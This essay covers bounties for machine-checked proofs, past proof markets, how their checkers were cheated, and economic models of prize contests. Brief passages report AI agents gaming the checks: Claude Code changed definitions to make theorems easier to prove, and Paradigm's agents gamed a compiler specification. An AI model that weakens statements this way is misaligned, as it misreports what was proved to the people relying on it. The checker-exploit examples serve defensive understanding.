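# Prizes for machine-checked proofs: paying solvers who need not be trusted

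## How a bounty for a machine-checked proof works

A bounty for a machine-checked proof is a public promise to pay for a proof of a particular theorem if a computer program accepts the proof. The sponsor, the person or organization offering the money, writes the theorem in a language the program can read and publishes it as a formal challenge. Anyone may then submit a proof, including a stranger, a known cheat or an AI system, because the program's verdict depends only on the submitted file.

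The scheme works because a proof can be much easier to check than to find. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with the AI system Claude, as 17 million lines of code for the proof-checking program Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that, on large machines, one independently written checker went through the entire proof in just under 28 minutes and another in a little over three. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result, before anyone had written the argument out for human readers.

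A sponsor paying for an ordinary proof has to rely on referees, who may not be able to confirm that it is correct. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes the case of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the journal's referees would say only that they were "99% certain" of it. A sponsor who had promised money for the theorem would have had to decide whether that was enough to pay. Hales then started a project to put the whole proof into machine-checkable form, which took until 2014.

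Mechanical checking still takes computing resources. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who looked over Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his first attempt ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and which checks each step. Lean dates from 2013; Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are older. A formal statement is the theorem to be proved, in such a language, together with every definition it relies on. Here is a very small one in Lean, in the form a sponsor might post:

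```
theorem bounty : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n := sorry
```

The line means that 0 + n equals n for every natural number n. `bounty` is only the theorem's name, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles a file that contains `sorry` but prints a warning. The sponsor's file, called the challenge file, contains the statement to be proved, with `sorry` in place of the proof.

The claim looks too obvious to need a proof, and whether it does depends on how one defines addition. The Lean textbook defines it by recursion on the second number: m + 0 is m, and m + (n + 1) is (m + n) + 1. Under that definition n + 0 = n holds immediately. The reverse, 0 + n = n, takes a proof by induction, which a solver could write like this:

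```
theorem bounty : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (bounty n)
```

The second line handles the case where the number is 0. Both sides then compute to the same thing, so `rfl` (for "reflexivity") proves they are equal. The third line assumes the theorem for n and adds one to both sides, which gives (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1. By the definition of addition, the left side is 0 + (n + 1), so the theorem also holds for n + 1. Lean would also accept the single name `Nat.zero_add` as a proof, because its standard library already contains this theorem. A sponsor who does not search the library first can end up paying for a proof that already exists.

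Before accepting either version, Lean translates it into a fully detailed proof and passes that to the kernel, the small part of the system that decides whether a proof is valid. Everything else in Lean, including its many automated tools for writing proofs, is outside the kernel. A bug in one of those tools may produce a bad proof, but the kernel checks what they produce, so users can add their own tools without putting the system's soundness at risk. For the same reason, Lean can check a proof from an unknown person or a language model without having to trust the source.

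On Lean's community forum, Jason Rute (2025) listed the replies one would want to be able to give to a person with a bad proof of an open problem: "your file doesn't compile", the theorem statement was changed, or the proof uses unwanted axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. In the example above, a cheat could prove n + 0 = n instead under the name `bounty`, or declare 0 + n = n as an axiom and then cite it. Lean would compile both files. So besides the kernel's check that the proof is valid, a sponsor needs a check that the solver has proved the posted statement from permitted axioms.

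### From reward to payout

The Manifund funding application *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean* sketches a scheme of this kind for AI safety. The applicant would write Lean challenges by hand, use a tool named Comparator to compare each submission with its challenge, and then pay. There are six stages between writing a challenge and paying, and the sponsor has to rely on something different at each.

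The sponsor first sets the reward. When Khoriaty (2024) raised the idea of bounties on the Lean users' forum, in *Is there a bounty system?*, another user, Bolton Bailey, pointed out that the value of a mathematical theorem is hard to quantify. For a theorem about software, the sponsor can at least ask what is at risk if it is false. The sponsor can also price the labour. *Agent Hunt* (2026) reports an experiment with competing AI agents in which 393 theorems carried effort-based bounties. Either way, the sponsor relies on an estimate, and solvers rely on the money being there when they finish. Depositing the reward with a third party would settle the solvers' worry.

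The sponsor then writes the statement, and no software can check that it is the intended one. As the developers warn in the Lean reference manual, Lean can establish only that someone has proved it. The sponsor has to rely on a reading of the challenge file and every definition it imports, because a formal statement that differs from what its author meant, called a misformalization, will pass through all later stages unnoticed. The text that needs reading is often short. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examines a release of ten machine-checked results in which the part that needed expert reading was 0.263 per cent of the whole, and nobody had read that part.

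A Lean file is a program, and parts of it run while Lean compiles it, so a hostile submission can attack the sponsor's computer or alter the challenge file before any checking starts. The usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. At this stage the sponsor trusts the sandbox and the operating system under it.

Lean's *Comparator* checks a submission in roughly these steps. It builds the challenge file and the submission separately, each in a sandbox, and exports both to a plain data format. It compares the two versions of the theorem and all the definitions that the statement uses. It then rejects any proof that relies on an axiom outside the sponsor's list, which normally contains the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. Finally, it replays the exported proof through the kernel. If every step succeeds, the solver has proved the posted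 statement, provided that the sponsor controlled the challenge file and its imports, had not compiled the submission beforehand, and used a sandbox and a kernel without exploitable faults. The last condition has become easier to meet. De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean comes with four additional kernels, so a soundness bug, which lets a checker accept a proof of something false, would have to be present in all of them to do harm.

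If two valid proofs arrive, the kernel accepts both, but its check doesn't show who was first or whether one solver copied the other. The sponsor settles priority by rules and records, such as the time each file arrived. A mistake matters little to a sponsor who only wants the theorem, but it matters to the solvers, who have to trust the sponsor's clock and everyone with access to the inbox.

Payment should follow automatically once the proof assistant accepts a proof, but it may not. Jireh Loreaux objected in Khoriaty's discussion that a sponsor could have both legitimate and illegitimate reasons to reject an accepted proof, and that "you need actual arbiters" at that point. A sponsor might find, for instance, that the proof exploits a mistake in the statement. Alexander Hicks suggested having a smart contract decide instead of the sponsor. This is a program on a blockchain that would release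 the money on receiving cryptographic evidence that the check had succeeded. It would protect solvers from a sponsor who changes their mind, but nobody could stop it from paying out on a badly written statement.

### Bug bounties, audit competitions and mathematics prizes

Few people have offered prizes for machine-checked proofs, so a lot of the evidence about paying strangers for results comes from older, partly similar institutions.

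A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. Typically a company publishes which systems are in scope and what it pays for each grade of severity. A researcher reports a flaw privately, and staff at the company or at a platform it has hired try to reproduce it. If they confirm the flaw, they grade it and pay the first person who reported it, so the payer is usually also the judge. A report qualifies if the flaw is real, in scope and new to the company. A machine could often decide whether the flaw is real, for example by running the researcher's attack on a test copy and checking whether it retrieves a secret planted there. But the price depends largely on how much harm the flaw could do to customers, which is a matter of judgement.

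In an audit competition, many reviewers search the same code for flaws before a deadline and share a fixed prize pot. These contests are common for smart contracts, where a single flaw can empty an account within minutes. After the deadline, judges group the reports that describe the same flaw, grade them and divide the money, so a reviewer's earnings depend on how many others found the same flaw. A machine can confirm that a given flaw exists by running a simulated attack. Grouping the reports is much harder to automate, and no test can show that the reviewers found every flaw, since a contest that turns up nothing may only have had poor reviewers. A proof of a theorem about all inputs, by contrast, covers even the cases nobody thought of.

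Mathematics prizes most resemble these bounties. A sponsor names a problem and a sum, and a solution counts once other mathematicians accept it, which can take years. Fukui gives the example of Grigori Perelman, who posted three preprints in 2002 and 2003 containing a proof of the Poincaré conjecture and never sent them to a journal. Several teams wrote long accounts that checked and completed the argument, and in 2010 Perelman declined the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize for it. For a prize like this, a machine alone could decide whether a proof was correct once the sponsor had fixed a formal statement.

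Some prizes are already moving toward machine-checked proofs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, cites a problem for which the mathematician Paul Erdős had offered $1,000. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon resolved it with a Lean proof written by ChatGPT. The Ramanujan Machine project ran a challenge in 2026 on formulas for mathematical constants. It kept its authors as judges but put formal proofs at the top of its list of acceptable submissions, partly to avoid an "overwhelming verification process". People must still choose the problem, since Lean will also certify trivial statements, such as 17 plus 18 equals 35, as Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

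### Bounties, grants and contracts

A sponsor who wants a theorem proved could instead fund a researcher or hire one. Grants pay for time in advance. Johan Commelin noted in Khoriaty's discussion that a typical academic grant covers a doctoral student or postdoc for one to three years, and if no proof results, the funder has still spent the money. Under a contract, the sponsor picks a supplier, and the two agree on a specified product, its price, and how to share the risk of failure. With a bounty, the sponsor pays only for a finished proof, so the solvers bear all the risk, and if five work on the same theorem, four may earn nothing.

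Kyle Miller asked in the same discussion why anyone would choose a system that leaves the people doing the work with so much uncertainty, when publishers do not commission a book's illustrations by inviting all comers and paying one of them. Mac Malone answered that a bounty benefits the buyer because a race produces results sooner, an open offer reaches solvers the buyer has never heard of, and a buyer who lacks the expertise to vet a contractor is harder to cheat this way. Bailey proposed auctioning the exclusive right to claim a bounty for a limited period, which would spare solvers the race and make the arrangement close to a contract.

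Of Malone's reasons, the one about vetting has the most force for machine-checked proofs. A prize can start a race or attract publicity without a kernel, but a buyer who cannot judge a mathematician usually cannot judge an ordinary proof either. The kernel removes that problem, but it restricts bounties to goals that someone can state exactly in advance. A grant can pay a person to work out the right definitions. The Manifund applicant concedes that theoretical AI safety is currently short of good definitions and conjectures more than of proofs, and a bounty is the wrong way to fund that work.

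### The effect of AI provers

When Khoriaty raised the subject in July 2024, Kim Morrison wondered how much computing people would pay for to get theorems proved, and expected this to become a real question soon. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, the company's system had by August 2026 proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a Lean collection drawn from a hard undergraduate mathematics competition. Each problem cost about $74 and took around six hours on average, and the most expensive cost $1,469. These problems have known solutions, and a research problem may cost far more.

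Even so, prices at this level weaken Miller's objection, since a solver who loses the race loses the money spent on computing, not a year of work. They also make it likely that many submissions will come from systems nobody can vouch for. The Lean reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code and recommends checking them with Comparator. The Manifund applicant was cautious because the coding agent Claude Code had occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.

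## Systems that have already paid for machine-checked results

In January 2014, somebody won almost a whole bitcoin by changing a definition to make a theorem easier, the same habit that made the Manifund applicant wary of Claude Code. The bitcoin came from Proof Market, a website that the programmer Yoichi Hirai ran in 2013 and 2014 for users of Coq (now Rocq). Since then, several other projects have offered money, tokens or points for results that a machine can check. Few have paid out much real money, so we can learn more from them about how people cheat than about how many honest solvers a reward attracts.

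### Proof Market and the meaning of "False"

Hirai (2017), in *Blockchains*, describes how the site worked. Anyone could post a Coq statement, with or without a bounty. A solver uploaded a proof with a bitcoin address and could set an additional price for it. If the site's copy of Coq accepted the proof, the solver collected the bounty, and the site kept the proof secret until somebody paid the additional price. Coq files can do more than state and prove theorems, so the site rejected any submission containing certain words, including "Load", "Declare", "Extract" and "ML".

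Hirai also offered 0.999 bitcoin for a proof of `False`. In Coq this is the name of a proposition that has no proof, and anyone who did manage to prove it could derive every other statement from it in one more step. A bounty on `False` is therefore a bug bounty on the checker, and if the checker is sound nobody should ever collect it. On 3 January 2014 somebody did, with this entry:

```
Inductive False := I.

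Theorem inhabitant : False.
Proof.
exact I.
Qed.
```

The first line defines a new proposition, also named `False`, and gives it a proof called `I`, which the theorem then cites. Coq correctly accepted the file because the new proposition does have a proof, but it isn't the proposition Hirai meant. The entry contains none of the banned words, and a longer list would not have helped much, since legitimate proofs also need `Inductive`, an ordinary Coq command. Hirai paid, noted on the site that the money was "well deserved", and put up a new bounty on `False`.

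The winner later wrote to Hirai to confess, and said he still hoped to prove Coq itself inconsistent. Hirai's account ends with "Indeed, anything was provable in Coq. I closed the site." So the redefinition cost Hirai one bounty, and he closed the market because of a fault in Coq that he does not identify.

Other people remember it a little differently. In the 2024 discussion that Khoriaty started, Kevin Buzzard recalled that whenever someone found a proof of `False`, all the bounties went at once, and that the people running the site eventually gave up. Ilmārs Cīrulis, who had earned about five euros there, remembered only that it was short-lived. Hirai's account is first-hand, comes with archived pages, and documents only one paid proof of `False`, while Buzzard offered his as an impression. But the danger Buzzard described is real, because a single soundness bug puts every open bounty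 at risk at once. A sponsor with a hundred small bounties could lose the money for all of them.

Word filters were still in use more than a decade after Proof Market. In *zero-trust AI benchmark*, Hatfield (2026) tested the model Gemini 3 Flash on 297 formal statements of unsolved conjectures, using a checker that banned 19 tokens and inspected the axioms. The only recorded success came after 178 seconds, on a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. Paul Lezeau then pointed out that the statement was a trivial upper bound, already in the literature, that the collection had mislabeled. Other users told Hatfield that the filter would miss known tricks and recommended Comparator, but no checker would have caught the wrong label.

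### The Bitcoin Piñata

In 2017 Hirai put 1,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into a wallet program he had proved correct and invited people to take the money. He concluded, "I trust bounties more than proof checkers." Such a bounty needs no judge, because a successful attacker already has the money.

An earlier prize worked on the same principle. In February 2015 the developers of MirageOS, a system for building small single-purpose servers, put a server online that held the key to 10 bitcoins. The server would send the key to anyone who presented a valid certificate from the one authority it trusted (Mehnert 2015, *Reviewing the Bitcoin Pinata*). Outsiders had no such certificate, so they had to break the encryption library, the network code, or the machine running them. The developers promised not to question anyone who took the bitcoins.

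By the end of June, visitors from 50,000 internet addresses had looked at the website, and a thousand addresses had opened more than 20,000 encrypted connections to the server. Nobody took the bitcoins. Much of the traffic was hardly an attack. One visitor, for example, typed "hi give me teh btcs". Mehnert singles out only about 150 failed connections as notable attempts. The developers' own connections exposed a minor memory-access error, which they fixed. Mehnert concluded that bounties are "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that a system has no vulnerabilities.

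An unclaimed proof bounty is just as hard to interpret, since the theorem may be false or too hard to prove, or the prize may be too small to justify the work.

The Piñata also required some trust. Attackers had to take the developers' word that the server ran the published code and held the key. Mehnert writes that a later version should be able to demonstrate both.

### Proofgold's record

Proofgold, a cryptocurrency that anonymous developers announced in June 2020, has a proof checker built into its blockchain. *Proofgold* (Brown, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Whoever first publishes a proof of a proposition becomes its registered owner, and only the owner of a proposition or of its negation can spend the bounty placed on it, so a disproof earns the bounty too. A solver must publish a commitment before revealing the proof, so that nobody can copy it in transit. The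 checker rejects a document after 150 million steps, because a short hostile proof could otherwise keep it running practically forever. A block holds at most 500 kilobytes, so a solver has to split a longer proof into lemmas.

Each of the first 5,000 blocks automatically placed a bounty of 25 "bars", the network's currency, on a pseudorandom proposition, to give newcomers something to earn. The developers generated these propositions in eight classes, from logical puzzles to equations in whole numbers. Some were hard, while others were only long. Brown and colleagues give an example that fills a line with set theory, most of it irrelevant because the formula ends in the claim that x₁ = x₁. They proved that one by hand and six others with an automated prover, and collected the bounties.

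One class of propositions with bounties was defective. The propositions concerned loops, a kind of algebraic structure with an identity element, but the definition did not require the identity to belong to the structure. This made the negation of every proposition in the class easy to prove. A Proofgold developer noticed, collected all the bounties and placed them again on corrected versions. The sponsors were lucky that a developer found the error first, because the system would have paid anyone who proved the negations.

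*Exploring Formal Math on the Blockchain* (Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2025) reports that solvers had resolved 2,836 of 13,142 bounties, or about 22 per cent, by April 2025. The rate varied widely by type of bounty. Solvers had resolved 38 per cent of the pseudorandom propositions by May 2022, which is about 1,900 if each of the first 5,000 blocks accounts for one bounty. In that case, at most about 940 of the other 8,100 or so, roughly one in nine, had been resolved by April 2025. The others were mostly propositions that people had chosen, such as textbook theorems and bounds on Ramsey numbers, a notoriously hard topic in combinatorics. The rate varied within that group too. In July 2021 someone placed 750 bars on each of 33 conjectures in category theory, and by May 2025 solvers had collected 14 of those bounties, three by disproof.

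The figures show that a network can check proofs and release rewards for years without a referee, but they provide very little evidence about whether rewards attract strangers. The researchers who report the figures also posted theories, wrote software for the network and collected bounties, and in at least one demonstration they published both the conjectures and the solutions. A count of resolved bounties doesn't separate insiders from outsiders. Rewards in bars are also hard to compare with wages.

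The sponsor's choice of proof language also matters. In April 2025, the largest open bounty was 5,000 bars on Fermat's Last Theorem. To collect it with Anthropic's Lean proof, someone would have to translate all 13 million lines into Proofgold's logic and cut the result into pieces of under 500 kilobytes.

### TheoremMarketplace and Carneiro's objection

Lean has far more users than Proofgold, and developers have tried more than once to attach a blockchain to it or to something like it. Devfolio's *Lemma* (2024) describes a hackathon project for posting theorems with bounties that a blockchain would release. In November 2024, Vadim Fomin took a similar idea to the Lean forum in *blockchain theorem bounties* (Fomin, 2024). He hoped to begin with small favours, such as a Lean user paying a graduate student ten dollars for help with a basic lemma.

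In Fomin's TheoremMarketplace, a smart contract holds the sponsor's deposit. When a solver submits a proof, the contract triggers a Lean check on an ordinary server and pays if the server reports success. Fomin disliked relying on that one server, since the point of a blockchain was to reduce the need for trust, but he thought running Lean on the blockchain itself would cost far too much. The marketplace used only play money from a test network. On the first day, Bolton Bailey earned 0.2 units of it by proving that if P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R.

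The first version of the checker pasted the theorem and the proof into one file, compiled it and looked for `sorry`. Within 40 minutes of the announcement, Kim Morrison asked for a bounty on `False` so that people could start pointing out holes. Geoffrey Irving asked whether all the bounties were already for `False`, since a proof of `False` can be used to prove any theorem. Forum members broke the checker, and after eight days Fomin replaced it with SafeVerify, which compares a submission with the posted statement.

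Mario Carneiro, who has written proof checkers, objected to the whole plan. Lean's developers had not designed it to resist attack, and had no need to, since nobody working on a shared formalization worries that a colleague will slip in a false axiom. Once a bounty depends on Lean, "every piece of code is its own bug bounty", and the money attracts people whose first thought is how to get round the rules. Carneiro expected attackers to empty any such fund several times, and cited the Coq market as a precedent. He also concluded that someone who wants a reasonable answer to a mathematical question may do worse by offering money, because the volunteers who answer most questions on the Lean forum have reputations to protect.

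Niels Voss replied that if the sums stay small, losing them now and then is tolerable because it shows which exploits work. Bailey thought that some level of effort would make Lean secure enough, and that the danger was users believing someone had made that effort when nobody had. Fomin answered that solvers deserve to know a sponsor can't cheat them, and that he would start small and pay for a security audit if the project grew.

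Proof Market supports Carneiro's argument about attackers. The argument about Lean is somewhat weaker now, because Lean's developers offer Comparator for this situation. Jason Rute judged in January 2026 that Comparator together with several independent checkers would be very secure, and added that it might be worth paying $1,000 to find a flaw in such a system. Whether Carneiro's point about reasonable answers matters depends on what the sponsor is buying. An ugly or opportunistic proof is good enough for a sponsor who only needs to know that a theorem holds, but it may pass Lean's check without helping a sponsor who hoped to understand why.

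Rute still had doubts about the statements, and one of the site's bounties soon turned out to be misstated. It was supposed to ask for a proof that π is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. The posted version said that π is not a root of any polynomial, which is false because it is a root of the zero polynomial. Rute remarked that at least nobody could lose any (fake) money on a false statement. Bailey, who had posted it by mistake, answered that with real money the deposit would be as good as lost, since the contract gave the sponsor no way to take it back. Damiano Testa suggested putting a second bounty on the disproof of every statement. Proofgold's rule has the same effect. It keeps money from getting stuck, but the sponsor then pays a stranger for finding a mistake.

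When a user asked in January 2026 about switching to real money, Fomin said he would do it if anyone found the site useful. Play money was enough to attract people who enjoy breaking proof checkers, but it gave nobody a reason to spend a month on a hard theorem. The bounties were mostly for textbook exercises, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes.

### Untrusted workers on verified software

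Agora is a research prototype designed to check that a compiled program obeys a security policy, such as never writing outside its own region of memory (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, *AGORA*, 2024). It turns that question into logical formulas, and the program complies if none of them has a solution. A solution means that either the program breaks the policy or the analysis behind the formula is wrong. Agora pays strangers, whom the paper calls bounty hunters, to look for solutions by any method they like, but they don't return a proof.

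When a hunter submits a solution, a small program checks it by substitution. A claim that no solution exists is much harder to check. Some solving programs can prove it, but others can't, and Chen and colleagues did not want to exclude those. So a hunter could answer "none" every time without searching and usually be right.

Agora addresses this by mixing the real formulas with planted ones that have known solutions. It rewrites all of them so that a hunter can't tell which is which, and varies the number of planted ones. A hunter who misses even one planted solution gets nothing for the whole bundle. One who finds them all but reports no solution to the real formulas earns a basic reward equal to the average computing cost of a bundle, and one who also finds a real bug earns more. Hunters who just rerun a well-known solver should therefore break even at best. Agora also runs several known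 solvers itself, so some checking happens even if no outsider takes part.

If 70 per cent of the "no bug" answers come from methods that differ from one another, 21 answers about a function give a better than 99 per cent chance that at least ten different methods have examined it. Chen and colleagues also have to assume that enough of the hunters are honest and able to find bugs. A sponsor who asks for a machine-checked proof needs neither assumption and can stop at the first valid submission. But Agora's planted tasks would suit a sponsor whose question has no proof format that all solvers can produce.

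Solidus, which the investment firm Paradigm launched in July 2026, asks strangers for proofs. It is a compiler, written in Lean, for Solidity, the most popular language for smart contracts. According to Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, AI agents wrote the part that exists so far in more than 1,700 hours of work, at a cost of about $150,000, and no human read or wrote any of the code. Humans had to decide which changes to the specification were acceptable, because when Paradigm left those decisions to the agents, the specification tended to drift, or the agents gamed it.

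The project opened with two contests. In one, contributors try to make the compiler produce more efficient programs, and each submission must prove the same correctness theorem as before. The theorem guarantees that any program the compiler produces behaves like the source program, but a compiler that refused every program would also satisfy it. Paradigm covers that gap with a hidden set of test programs, and expects some submissions to exploit other gaps.

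The second contest, Spec Hunt, tests the specification itself. Solidity has no official formal definition, so Paradigm wrote one and asks people to find programs that behave differently under it than under the standard compiler. Software confirms each difference by running the program, and an AI agent then repairs the definition or passes the case to a human. This is a bug bounty on a formal statement, and it works because the statement can be checked against an existing compiler. A new mathematical definition usually has no such reference. Under Paradigm's published rules, a valid finding earns one point on a leaderboard and no money.

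### Real money in 2025 and 2026

OpenMath, a platform from the blockchain project Shentu Chain and the security company CertiK, is the closest successor to Proof Market. Sponsors post Coq statements with a deposit of at least one CTK, Shentu's token, and anyone can add to the reward. Solvers must submit a fingerprint of the proof first and the proof itself within 15 minutes, according to Shentu Chain's *OpenMath Learn Doc*. CertiK has since added support for Lean and sponsored a student competition that used the platform. One promotion, CertiK's *OpenMath*, lists total rewards of 17,750 CTK, which is the amount offered, not the amount solvers earned.

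OpenMath doesn't let solvers alter the sponsor's code, but they may add statements before it and between its parts. This rule looks risky. Unless the platform checks for it, a solver could redefine an existing name, as the winner did on Proof Market in 2014. Shentu Chain's guide describes no such check.

The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun is offering much larger sums through a prize he announced under his own name in September 2026. 肖 (2026) describes the rules in *孙宇晨推出AI诺奖，头像名称全是自己，但第一名没来领671万*. The list has 1,022 mathematical problems in five tiers. Each problem in the top tier carries a fixed $1 million, and a committee decides the amounts in the other four. A result qualifies only if it has a complete Lean proof. Whoever solved the problem gets 70 per cent, and whoever put the proof into Lean gets 30 per cent. Claimants receive the money in cryptocurrencies pegged to the dollar,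 once the organizers have confirmed their identities and contributions.

The first 66 results that the organizers recognized already had complete Lean proofs, so Sun's awards for them can't show that a promise of money leads anyone to prove a theorem. Payment was also slow. OpenAI had not claimed the $1 million assigned to its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, by the time 肖 wrote. In October, Toon reported in *Winners of the Justin Sun Prize named… but still no prize* (2026) that it was still unclear what the winners would get, or when. In a press release of 25 November, *Justin Sun Prize and MathDB Award First Prize for Lean Formalization* (Office of Justin Sun, 2026), the sponsor announced a first confirmed award from its collaboration with MathDB, for a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, but a payer's announcement is weaker evidence than a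 solver's word that the money has arrived.

Two days later, 星島頭條's *數學難題黎曼猜想證明獲核驗 「孫宇晨獎」開放100萬美元獎勵申領* (2026) reported that the organizers had opened claims for the $1 million prize on the Riemann hypothesis after several independent checks of the Lean proof. It said Levent Alpöge's team could expect $300,000, the share for formalization. According to 肖's account of the rules, a team that both solves a problem and formalizes the proof receives the full sum. The lower figure may mean that the organizers want something besides a successful Lean check before they release the other $700,000.

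## How the reward affects who takes part and how hard they try

The systems described so far have paid out too little to show how much money it takes to get a stranger to work on a hard theorem. Better evidence comes from programming contests and bug bounties, where researchers have measured how people respond to larger prizes and to more rivals. A simple model of a bounty as a race shows what to look for in that evidence.

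### A model of the race

Suppose a sponsor offers a prize V and n solvers try for it. Each has the same probability p of finding a proof, independently of the others, and each pays a cost c whether or not the attempt succeeds. If several succeed, chance decides who was first. The probability that everybody fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the sponsor gets a proof, and pays V, with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Because the solvers are all alike, each can expect an equal share of that payment:

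V × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / n

Another solver will join only if this amount, worked out with the newcomer included, is at least c.

Take a prize of $10,000, a success rate of 0.1 and a cost of $500 each. A lone solver can expect $1,000. With 16 solvers each can expect $509, which still covers the cost, but with 17 it is only $490, so entry stops at 16. Together they spend $8,000, and the sponsor has an 81 per cent chance of getting a proof. Other prizes give these results:

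| Prize | Solvers who enter | Their total spending | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 | $500 | 10% |
| $7,500 | 9 | $4,500 | 61% |
| $10,000 | 16 | $8,000 | 81% |
| $20,000 | 39 | $19,500 | 98% |

Nobody enters when the prize is below $5,000. The chance of a proof rises steeply between $5,000 and $10,000, and beyond that extra money mostly pays for duplicated work. Raising the prize from $10,000 to $20,000 increases the chance of a proof by 17 percentage points, while the solvers spend another $11,500.

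Much of the work is wasteful even with a $10,000 prize. If the theorem is worth $10,000 to the sponsor, the seventh solver adds about $531 of expected value and the eighth only $478, which is less than the cost of the attempt. The eighth still enters because part of a newcomer's expected winnings comes from reducing the other solvers' chances. The sponsor has little reason to object, since the losers pay for their own attempts.

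### Solvers who fail together

The model treats each attempt as independent, which is reasonable for strangers with different training but not for sixteen people running the same AI system. The copies learned from the same data, so they tend to try the same approaches and get stuck at the same step. In the extreme case they all succeed or all fail, and the chance of a proof stays at 10 per cent however many enter. Two solvers could then each expect to win $500, just enough to cover their costs, and a third would expect to lose money. If sixteen entered anyway, because each believed the attempts were independent, they would spend $8,000 in total for a 10 per cent chance of a proof.

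Real systems fall somewhere in between, since the same system can produce different attempts at the same problem. Suppose there is an even chance that the system is capable of proving the theorem, and that if it is, each copy succeeds 20 per cent of the time. A single attempt still succeeds one time in ten, as before, but only eight solvers enter and the chance of a proof is 42 per cent. No prize can raise that chance above 50 per cent unless it attracts a solver who works differently. A sponsor who counts entrants without checking which systems they use will overestimate the chance of a proof.

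### More rivals, less effort

The model also assumes that p stays the same as the field grows. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested this on TopCoder, a platform where programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems and software scored their answers. Entrants competed in groups of up to 20. Some people registered and didn't turn up, so group sizes varied more or less by accident, and the researchers could compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem. They had 9,661 group results on 645 problems, from 2001 to 2007.

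Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a group by about 4.6 points, from a mean of 283. Scores at the 90th percentile fell more, by 9.4 points. Boudreau and colleagues interpret this as a loss of effort, since each person had a smaller chance of winning. But the winning score fell by less than one point, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. With more people trying, somebody was more likely to do exceptionally well, which roughly made up for the lost effort.

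The balance depended on the problem. About half of the problems each belonged to a single recognized type with a standard method. In one of these, competitors had to work out how far a stack of playing cards can reach over the edge of a table, and 82 per cent of the submitted solutions were correct. On such problems, each added competitor lowered the winning score by about 5.5 points. Other problems combined several fields. One about basketball strategy drew on geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. On these mixed problems, each added competitor raised the winning score by about two points.

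A sponsor who buys a proof cares only about the best entry, so these results favour open entry for a theorem that nobody knows how to approach. If the method is known and the work is mostly translation into Lean, a few invited solvers or an ordinary contract may do better. But nearly all the groups had between 15 and 20 members, and everyone in them had already set aside the 75 minutes, so the study can't show whether having many rivals would deter someone from starting a month's work. TopCoder's competitors could also see their rivals' ratings, while solvers for a proof bounty may not know how many rivals they have.

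### What a larger reward buys

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010, after about a decade with little change. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it, using 957 confirmed bugs from 487 people. The number of bugs per month rose by about 37 per cent. They estimated that the elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid, was 0.2, so doubling the average reward would bring in only about a fifth more bugs.

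For bugs in Google's most sensitive systems, the elasticity was 7.2. The program received about six of these in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after it. With so few cases, the estimate is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 2.2 to 32). Google redrew the categories in its reward table at the same time, so some of the jump may come from relabelling. When Wang and colleagues left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty program in October, the rise in the total disappeared, but the rise in the most valuable bugs remained.

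The higher rewards hardly changed the number of newcomers per month, and most newcomers never found a valid bug. The increase came from a small group of unusually productive newcomers and from established researchers who turned to the more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that some participants report bugs they happen to run into, and beyond a certain point more money makes no difference to them, while others hunt bugs for a living and go where the pay is best.

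If solvers of proof bounties behave similarly, a sponsor who raises the reward on a hard theorem is bidding for the time of a few capable people or companies. Raising all rewards by the same percentage would then waste money on easy theorems, which somebody would have proved for less.

An older study also linked money to participation. In a conference transcript from the US consumer-protection agency, the FTC (2016), Jens Grossklags describes work with Mingyi Zhao and Peng Liu on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for other organizations. An extra $100 in a program's expected bounty went with about three more reports, after allowing for the program's popularity and overall activity on the platform. This is a correlation, and companies that pay well may differ in other ways. A third of the programs paid nothing, yet they received 20 per cent of all contributions.

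### Falling returns

Participation also fades with time. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programs on HackerOne and found that most discoveries came within weeks of launch. After that the rate fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so the tenth week brought about 40 per cent as many finds as the first.

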